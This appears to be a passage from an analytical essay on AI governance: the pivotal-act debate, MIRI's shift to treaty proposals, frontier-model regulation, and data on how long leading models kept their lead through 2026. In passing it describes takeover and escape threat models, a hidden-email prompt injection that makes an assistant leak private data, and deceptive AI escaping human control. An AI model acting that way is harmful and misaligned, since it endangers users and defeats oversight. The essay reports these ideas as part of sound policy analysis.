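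Yudkowsky replied that the proposal only sounded gentler because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices and monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a shocking example to be frank about how frightening all such plans are. His demand for details was fair, but he had told Ngo the year before that he was keeping his own preferred act secret, so nobody could compare the two plans.

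Another commenter, who had worked on secure hardware and software, wondered how the system would recognize a rogue AI, and what it would do about one in China or Russia. The discussion identified problems with both imprecise and precise detectors. Imprecise detectors would shut down harmless computers if they acted quickly and miss the rogue AI if they acted slowly. Precise detectors would either have to solve a very hard problem correctly the first time or rely on updates, which would give a rogue AI a way in. A single laboratory would face the same difficulty, and spreading the work among many countries doesn't remove it.

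### Whether outsiders would ever help

Critch had called the argument for pivotal acts a fallacy, but several commenters on his April post thought the argument's supporters were just more pessimistic about politics than he was. One wrote that almost everyone who talks about pivotal acts imagines a world in which they are worried about extinction and most organizations aren't. If they can't persuade the United Nations to care, the commenter argued, it doesn't help to tell them that the job belongs to the United Nations, because "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The same commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action by one group is harmful. Another thought supporters would admit that their strategy would probably fail but expect regulation to be even less likely to work.

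A third commenter argued that the less technical ability a plan has, the more political ability it needs, and vice versa. Somebody with an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, and an all-powerful world leader would need no AI, but the commenter held that any realistic plan requires some of each. Critch liked this and said he had thought of writing a follow-up on the boundary between technical and political ability.

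Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, gave the fullest reply, under Critch's second post. He welcomed the idea of processes but didn't want people to rule out acts in advance. He expected safety-conscious projects to be slower than reckless ones already, and thought extra steps and participants might slow them further or hide flaws in their plans. He also argued that a careful project that refuses to act becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the world may become more likely to suffer one. He compared this to American regulators' restrictions on COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, which made it less likely that a bad test would hurt someone, though the lack of tests did far more harm.

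Bensinger also offered a gentler example, in which an AGI could create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers. The copies would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene only when something dangerous was about to happen. This would destroy much less property, but one group would still be watching everyone else, so it only partly addresses Critch's worry about fear.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, October 2022), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, addressed who has the right to carry out a pivotal act. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since none existed, he thought the job fell to whoever was at the scene, and he doubted that a committee would do it well. The title refers to his condition that those who prevent the catastrophe shouldn't use the opportunity to impose their own values on the future. This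 follows the order of MIRI's 2017 chain, in which somebody first ends the danger and humanity then takes its time to decide what it wants.

The condition is a good one, but nobody outside the project could enforce it. Christiano made a closely related point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also from June 2022. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discussed involve a laboratory gaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard a covert takeover would be, how strongly governments would respond and "how toxic this kind of plan is".

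Christiano's disagreement about technology went further than Critch's. He had argued since 2018 that slightly worse systems would come before any very powerful one, and he now applied this to safety, arguing that aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research and show people convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI was. They could also do the profitable things that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these contributions would need to be decisive. He thought the search for a single act gave people an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should do.

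He was almost as pessimistic about governments as MIRI was. He thought the world might well respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk, and the pandemic had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to a challenge. Still, he gave an unusually successful agreement to restrict AI much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. If Yudkowsky was right that alignment would almost certainly fail, it was odd to reject diplomacy in favor of a plan that depended on an aligned superintelligence. This seems to be the most damaging objection to pivotal acts, because it relies on Yudkowsky's own pessimism about alignment.

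### How much the idea cost its supporters

Critch's claim that the plan would damage an institution's relations is plausible, but his evidence is mostly his own experience. He didn't name any recruit who had turned down a job or any funder who had withdrawn for this reason. He had heard the argument from dozens of people. When he pressed them, at least a dozen turned out to mean it, and others said they had been exaggerating. He also reported that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to hold the view. He wanted fewer ambiguous jokes on the subject because they could frighten people who took them literally.

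The companies' apparent disagreement with the idea doesn't show that the idea is harmful. A company might reject it because its managers expect several developers to stay close in capability, or because they think the idea is wrong. A company that did intend a pivotal act would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

MIRI is the better test of whether the idea drove people away, because it was the institution most closely associated with it. MIRI laid out its reasoning in the same 2017 post that asked for donations, and the fundraiser passed its highest target of $1.25 million. It also reported hiring two engineers and being on generally good terms with leading developers. In 2021 the people who joined its published conversations included Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom directed large sums to AI safety. But most of these people already knew and respected MIRI, and the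 2017 post described the idea in mild, technical language. This evidence shows that the idea didn't cut MIRI off from sympathizers, but not how a government official or a rival's chief executive would have reacted.

The two sides largely agreed that there was a stigma around pivotal acts. Bensinger guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act necessary weren't willing to discuss it openly. He considered this a reason for more candour, since people could not correct views that nobody would state. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, reported that many people took the term to mean using AGI to take over the world. Like Bensinger's guess, this is personal testimony. Mayer urged these people to read Arbital's page and gave an example, "Omniscient ML Researchers", of a pivotal act with no central controller. The confusion isn't surprising, though, since Yudkowsky's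 best-known illustration was an act of coercion.

Yudkowsky's article in TIME on 29 March 2023, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should track the sale of AI chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. At a White House briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter read out his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. That June, in an essay arguing that AI would save the world, the investor Marc Andreessen cited calls for airstrikes and nuclear war as examples of how extreme people worried about AI had become. Yudkowsky added a clarification that he meant states enforcing an agreement and did not support violence by individuals.

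Yudkowsky's article brought ridicule and gave opponents something to quote for years, but it didn't shut him out of public debate. He gave a TED talk within weeks, and that September TIME included him in its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. When he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and several former national security officials endorsed it. But both the article and the book call for governments to act together by treaty, so their reception doesn't show what would have happened to an AI company that announced it would disable its competitors' computers, which is the case Critch was writing about.

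### MIRI's turn to an international halt

By the time of the TIME article, MIRI had largely stopped relying on an aligned AI to end the danger. In 2020 it had said that the research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI later said that in 2021 and 2022 it had looked for more promising plans, talked with other researchers and written up its views. It thought these discussions and writings had helped people understand its position.

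In its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI put policy first, communications second and research third. Its policy goal was for the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. A commenter on the update wrote that the leading answer to how things might go well was worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to make people more intelligent, copy human minds into computers or find some other way out.

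MIRI's 2024 plan keeps much of the 2017 chain. There is still a dangerous period to end and a safer one to reach, and greater human intelligence was one of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act. But in the 2024 plan a group of governments, rather than a careful project with a technological lead, would end the danger. MIRI had come to think that nobody would solve alignment in time for the first plan to work. This reason is closer to Christiano's objection than to Critch's, because MIRI didn't give up the plan over what others thought of it.

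In May 2025 two MIRI researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compared four directions the world might take in "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction". Governments might regulate lightly and leave development to companies. The United States might run a national project to reach superintelligence first. States might hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Or they might build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and then use it. Barnett and Scher judged these by the risks of losing control of AI, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and favoured the off switch. They treated a lone winner mainly as an outcome to avoid.

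Scher, Barnett and two colleagues published a draft treaty that November. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the size of training runs and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. It would prohibit training that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 required. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips and inspect how people used them. The four thought the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it at once, but that better training methods could weaken it.

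The draft agreement is close to what Critch wanted in 2022, with many states sharing the power to shut down dangerous AI and no company planning to use it alone. It also has to answer Yudkowsky's question to him about countries that refuse. Members could act against a country outside the agreement that kept building, using force as a last resort. The use of force had drawn most of the criticism of the TIME article. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

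## The 2023 turn to regulating frontier models

While MIRI was giving up on a careful project that would use AGI to end the danger, most AI governance researchers were turning to rules that governments should impose on several AI companies at once. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) gave the fullest early account of such rules. An essay written half a year earlier by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stands partway between the two approaches.

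### Karnofsky's minefield

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) imagines a company that may be about to build extremely powerful AI. If the company hurries, its AI may cause a global catastrophe, but if it waits, somebody less careful may build the dangerous system instead. Even if its own AI is powerful and safe, others may still be building unsafe AI, and the company has to decide what to do about them. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem and compares it to a race through a minefield, in which everyone wants to be ahead but a single mine could endanger all the racers.

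Much of this comes from the older view that one project would lead. Karnofsky had already worked through the problem for a single imaginary company, Magma, that thinks it can build transformative AI within a year. He wants careful developers to stay ahead of careless ones and keep dangerous information from them. Once the careful developers can trust their own AI, they should deploy it quickly to help contain everyone else's, which he calls defensive deployment. He also suggests that two racing companies might merge, much as OpenAI had proposed in 2018.

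Karnofsky differs from MIRI over who would contain dangerous AI. He hopes that careful actors, including governments, will collectively have enough power to do it. In his most hopeful sequence, researchers first develop tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies promise not to build or deploy a system that fails. Employees and investors then press newer companies to promise the same, and governments later write the promises into regulations and treaties. Finally, states watch for projects that use huge amounts of computing power without explaining their safety practices. Force is still part of the plan, but states would use it. The United States already watches for foreign nuclear weapons programmes without asking permission, and Karnofsky thought it might respond to a dangerous AI project with sanctions, cyberwarfare or even military attack. If somebody seemed about to deploy a dangerous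 AI, he thought governments might have to act drastically on limited information.

Karnofsky also expected safe AI to protect people simply by being common. If many companies use AI to find and repair security holes, an equally capable hostile AI will find fewer holes to exploit. It will also have more trouble making money and gaining allies if it has to compete with safe systems.

He was not confident any of this would work. Even if making AI safe took only about 10% more effort, he thought the situation would be nerve-wracking, because so many companies might skip it. He also saw that a developer could easily persuade itself that its systems were safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has the same weakness, because OpenAI has the most to lose and also decides whether its rival is careful. An outside regulator that applies the same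 tests to every developer would remove much of the problem.

### Three problems for a regulator

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deceiving people. They didn't think any model then in use had reached this level, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

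"Frontier AI Regulation" called the first difficulty the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error falls quite smoothly, but some skills can appear abruptly. Language models had suddenly become able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi. Users also find abilities that the developer missed. For example, people discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. A regulator who inspects a model only on the day of its release may therefore miss what it will be able to do a year later.

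The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is available. An attacker might hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send them the user's private data. Developers also can't see the context that makes a use harmful. A company that wants an internal memo and a propagandist who wants a fake news story both need the model to write well.

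The third, the proliferation problem, arises because models cost vastly more to train than to run. In 2023 training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. Models spread when developers publish them, thieves steal them or rivals reproduce them. Users posted Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its announcement, against Meta's terms. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that beat it on many tests. Researchers took about two years to publish an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

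### Standards, visibility and licences

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a remedy with three parts. Governments would bring together AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would learn what developers were doing through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third part is enforcement. The mildest option is voluntary certification, which they thought would probably not be enough. A stronger one is an authority that can investigate and fine developers, and the strongest is a licence that a developer needs before it may act.

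Regulators could require a licence to release a model, as with a new medicine, or to build one, as with experimental aircraft. The case for licensing development is that thieves can steal a model before its release and that a company may use a model internally without releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved licences for the highest-risk work and thought that requiring them for the AI of 2023 could be excessive. They also warned that a regulator without expert staff would depend on the companies for information and might end up serving those companies' interests.

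The draft standards would require a developer to assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, let outside experts examine it, match its release to the risk, and keep assessing it after release. If a model could help design vaccines but also predict which changes to a virus would defeat them, the developer might release it with strict safeguards, such as identity checks on users and limits on what they can ask for. If the model could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture on its own, the developer shouldn't release it and should consider deleting it.

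### What the proposal assumes about developers

Anderljung and colleagues expect regulators to oversee multiple developers. They also discuss auditors, businesses that build on the developers' models, smaller firms that need help with compliance costs, and criminals and hostile governments who might get hold of a model. They never mention a singleton, a decisive strategic advantage or a pivotal act. They consider a developer's dominance only as a possible side effect of their own proposal, since licensing might centralize power "with the companies licensed to develop the most capable AI systems". As a remedy, they propose giving authorities the power to stop abuses of market dominance and supporting wide access to low-risk AI. They also worry that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict AI.

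Under the proposal, a company could get its licence, pass every assessment, release nothing dangerous, and still use its best model internally to speed up its own research until it was years ahead of everyone else, without breaking any rule. The regulator might know about this from the reporting requirements, and if development required a licence, it could withdraw that licence. But the draft standards contain no instruction to treat the lead itself as a danger.

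Anderljung and colleagues suggested a standard that might unintentionally limit how far one developer could get ahead. Developers would avoid large jumps in capability, perhaps by capping each new model at some multiple of the computing power used for the largest model known to be safe. If the multiple were four and that model had used 2 × 10^25 calculations, the next one could use no more than 8 × 10^25. The cap would hold back the leader more than its rivals. The 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown work similarly.

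The scheme also depends on the number of developers staying small. Its designers assume that building advanced models will continue to require large resources, and they say that quite different rules might be needed if millions of people could do it. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, estimated around this time that fewer than a hundred organizations, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough computing power. That is few enough to list and inspect easily, but far more than a single project racing ahead alone.

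### Plans that kept one project

Several people still proposed a single project in 2023, but they wanted governments to create it deliberately. In April the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small stake in Anthropic. He proposed a thought experiment called the Island, in which experts would do all work on superintelligent AI in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Any other attempt to build it would be illegal, and companies could sell the AI outside the Island only once it was provably safe. He didn't say who would run the facility, but his model was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that member governments run together, and he wanted a practical plan to turn the leading companies into something similar. He also quoted OpenAI's promise to "merge and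 assist" and wrote that it was time to do so.

Nobody built the Island, the international body Hogarth proposed for AGI research, and he had explained why it was unlikely. It would need an unusual degree of political will, and he expected the race to continue until a catastrophe woke up the public and governments. By his count, at least eight organizations had raised $20 billion between them in 2023 to pursue AGI, and their investors had no reason to hand the work to such a body. In June the British government made him chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests models from competing companies rather than bringing development under one organization.

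The most detailed plan came that October in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). Member states would run MAGIC under a treaty, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions, and it would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would order cloud computing companies to block any training run above a set size, and would control exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside. Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, make them provably safe, and only then build anything more capable. Members would share scientific discoveries and profits. *Taking control* (2023) would also have MAGIC prevent anyone else from illegally developing advanced AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains draft legal text for a worldwide moratorium.

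MAGIC would have been much stricter than the rules that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 calculations for MAGIC, the figure that MIRI's researchers also chose for their draft treaty in 2025. Anderljung and colleagues would have exempted training runs below about 10^26 calculations, a hundred times higher, and estimated that a run of that size would cost something like $100 million. At the same price per calculation, a run at MAGIC's limit would cost about $1 million.

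Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that they did not address political feasibility, and the lack of it is the clearest reason nobody adopted their plan. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries might ban large training runs at home first and then build a treaty on those bans. The American government would have had to halt its own leading industry before knowing whether China would follow. They also point out that the moratorium works better when more countries join, but secrets are safer when fewer countries have people inside the laboratory. They would let many countries into the moratorium and few into the most advanced research, so most members would have to trust a laboratory they can't see into. They don't say how members would vote on what the laboratory builds, although Bostrom's objection about putting all the eggs in one basket fully applies.

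Other people called for a "CERN for AI" but meant different things. The scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the world might need something like CERN, international and neutral, that worked on AI safety. His version would not have forbidden anyone else's work. The same month, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that there could be an agreed limit on how fast capabilities grow. They didn't say what would happen to a company that refused to join. CERN is a weak precedent for a monopoly. It has the largest accelerator because accelerators are expensive, and no treaty stops another country from building one. Governments have been willing to fund a common laboratory, but unwilling to make it the only one. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der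 Leyen, compared a new European investment programme for AI to CERN, but the programme pays for shared computing centres and doesn't restrict AI work elsewhere.

### Many developers written into law

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which places a particularly strong responsibility for safety on developers of frontier AI. It has no legal force and doesn't ask anyone to stop or merge. Its most lasting products are probably the testing institutes that Britain and the United States announced that week, both since renamed.

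Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, lists what governments might require, citing Biden's order, the EU's AI Act, British guidance and the work of Anderljung and colleagues. All of these sources include much the same provisions, such as risk assessments and security measures.

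The EU's 2024 AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that may carry systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

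In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state. It has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its own law for frontier developers in 2026.

| Source | Calculations used in training | What happens above that line |
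|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10^24 | Only the consortium may train the model |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26, as an example | Safety standards apply, and perhaps a licence |
| California's law | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents |

The laws impose the same duties regardless of how many companies cross the threshold or how far ahead any of them is. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A company that used an obedient AI to gain power over everyone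 else might never cause such an incident.

### Why the change happened

Arguments that no single project would pull ahead probably helped to prepare the field before 2021, but there is little sign of them in the central document of the shift, *Frontier AI Regulation*. Dafoe cited Hanson and Drexler in 2020 when he widened the field. None of the 286 references in *Frontier AI Regulation* is to either of them, or to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and Christiano appears only for technical work on safety. Anderljung and colleagues also spend part of an appendix defending the claim that abilities can emerge suddenly, against critics who called it a mirage, so they hadn't assumed many developers because they expected smooth progress.

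The evidence that embarrassment kept the idea of a single winner out of published work is so far only personal testimony from the dispute over pivotal acts, where Bensinger guessed that many people were keeping quiet. Early drafts or private letters that included a single winner would be stronger evidence if the published versions left it out. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks Dafoe, Garfinkel, Karnofsky and Ngo, who all knew the older debate well, but they could equally have thought it unwise to mention or irrelevant. Hogarth's career counts against a general stigma, because a government gave him a senior post two months after he called for a worldwide monopoly on superintelligence in a leading newspaper. People seem to have found it shameful for one company to plan to stop the others, but not for governments to do so.

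The evidence is much stronger that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, created a political opening. By the following April the British government had committed £100 million to its taskforce, and the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the American military, had told a Senate committee that the country needed a licensing regime. In May senators held a hearing on rules for AI. Two polls found 52% and 70% support for a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Anderljung and colleagues cite all of this. But the same opening also led to the Island and MAGIC, so it explains why people wrote so many proposals in 2023 better than why most of the proposals assumed several developers. Some of the ideas were also older. Jess Whittlestone, one of six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, had argued in 2021 that governments should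 monitor AI development.

The needs of a government audience explain the content better. Regulators apply general rules to a class of firms, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote for regulators throughout. They compare AI with aviation, medicines, banking and dangerous pathogens, and they devote an appendix to drafting a definition that a company could apply before it starts training. The 24 of them came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, and being named on the paper did not mean endorsing all of it. A group like that tends to publish what all its members can accept. The best evidence for this explanation would be the same people describing a single winner to colleagues and an industry to officials. The career of Cullen O'Keefe, another of the six lead authors, offers something close. In 2020 he led the work on the Windfall Clause, a plan for the case in which one company earns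 a large share of the world's income. But he may have changed his mind in the three years between the two. Not all officials think like regulators, either. Defence officials are used to asking who will be strongest, and writing for them might have produced something closer to the older view.

The remaining possible explanation for the turn to regulating several companies is the market. If competitors had visibly kept pace with one another, researchers would have had a good reason to plan for several developers. Anderljung and colleagues collected copying times that seem to show competitors keeping pace, but they used them to warn that dangerous models would spread, not to argue that no company could get far ahead. They also noted that their examples weren't necessarily typical, and that later research had found one of the copies, a cheap imitation of ChatGPT, to be much less capable than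 the original. When they published, GPT-4 had been on sale for almost four months and no competitor had clearly matched it. The market can therefore hardly have caused the turn, though it may have justified it afterwards, depending on how quickly the others caught up.

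## How long leading AI developers have kept their lead, 2022 to 2026

GPT-4 kept its lead for almost eight months after "Frontier AI Regulation" appeared in July 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, 352 days after GPT-4's release, according to the research group Epoch AI. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days. People who expected one project to pull far ahead would not have predicted this, at least for models offered to the public.

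The record begins in 2023 because Epoch AI doesn't score older models. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any of them led for as long as GPT-4 did.

### How Epoch AI compares models

A single test can't measure progress over three years, because a test that was hard in 2023 is trivial by 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combines scores from more than 50 standard tests, called benchmarks. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both.

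The index assumes that a model of capability C scores, on average, 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If D is 150 and s is 0.3, models rated 145, 150 and 155 should score about 18%, 50% and 82%. On an easier benchmark, with D at 130, all three would score about 99% or more, so their scores would be almost no help in telling which is best.

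Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests how well AI works on its own. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

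The index has some weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on famous benchmarks. Old scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data, and any rise in the top score, however small, counts as a change of leader. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In a later version of the table GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Fable 5 has 161.0, so Fable 5 no longer counts as ever having led. Both scores have an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170.

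### Leads by model and leads by company

Epoch AI's table, sorted by release date and developer, shows that in most of the seventeen changes OpenAI replaced its own model at the top. OpenAI led for 194 days from 12 September 2024, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Google led for 22 days, until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. OpenAI then led for 216 days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Google led for 23 days before OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and OpenAI still led when Epoch AI's count stopped in June 2026.

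So OpenAI was in front for more than nine-tenths of the time from September 2024 to June 2026, which sounds much more like a single leader than a median of seven weeks does. But its margins were small. What matters for a decisive advantage is how long other companies took to match each leading OpenAI model:

| OpenAI model | Released | First model from another company to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
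| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

After GPT-4, the strongest competitors took about two to three and a half months to catch up. The last two rows are less exact than they look because they depend on differences of less than one point. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro, but Anthropic didn't get the lead because OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day, and it scored 0.3 points higher.

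The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for why models now lead only briefly: rivals respond faster, and each new leader improves on the last by less than GPT-4 did. Companies also release models more often. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress now comes after a model ships, through further training or more time to think about each question. A company that releases four small upgrades a year will appear to have shorter leads than one that combines them into one large release, even if its distance from its rivals is the same.

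The lead kept changing after June. On an index run by another organization, Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied in early September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of both by the end of the month.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anybody can download and run the models. How far these open-weight models lag behind the leading models indicates how soon a capability spreads beyond the control of the company that first had it. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points.

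The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The six-month figure fits the 8-point gap better, because the top score rose from 150 to 161.3 in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and 8 points take six months at that pace. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored just below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older.

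Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with what they measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis index, though the best closed model scored 9 points higher. Epoch AI reports that open models do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The most recent figures, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the lag at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

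Open models can still do harm despite a lag of this length. Epoch AI's researchers reported on 29 October 2026 that they had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Open models have also become more useful than their position on an index might suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

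Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the gap between the United States and China is similar to the gap between closed and open models. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. That is longer than the gap between the leading American companies, but far shorter than the Soviet Union's 49-month lag with the fission bomb.

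### How followers catch up

The simplest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Even when the leader publishes little, other researchers can often reconstruct the method. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, well before anyone published a full equivalent. Knowledge also spreads when researchers gossip or change jobs.

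Knowing that an approach works helps competitors catch up with the leader. Bostrom compares such followers to a cyclist sheltering behind the rider in front. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length before answering made it much better at mathematics and programming. Other laboratories then knew the approach was worth funding. Several had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power.

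Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models made by Alibaba, another Chinese company. R1 solved 79.8% of problems in a mathematics competition. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters solved 72.6%, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many solved 28.9%. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a model's ability, but much less of it to very small models. It also doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

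Training also gets cheaper for everyone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a company matching the first developer's model two years later would need a ninth of the computing power. Companies can mostly buy chips from the same supplier, Nvidia, or rent them from the same few cloud providers. American export controls make this harder for Chinese companies, though some smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

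Having more computing power is still an advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that a leader can copy its followers as easily as they copy it, and that distillation probably reduces the computing power a follower needs by several times, but not by ten. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes up a factor of five, a factor of two remains. Ordinary efficiency gains would make up that difference in roughly seven or eight months, assuming the follower's computing power doesn't grow. Chinese models have lagged by about that long.

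There is less evidence that followers save on experiments. Companies spend most of their research computing power on experiments rather than on the final training runs of the models they release. A follower that knows what works should need fewer experiments. Epoch AI compared three companies and found that MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai didn't.

### DeepSeek's R1

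The best-known case of fast-following is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. This was 130 days after OpenAI released its first reasoning models and 34 days after it released the full version of o1. According to Epoch AI, o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' scores, and R1 scored higher on five. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1.

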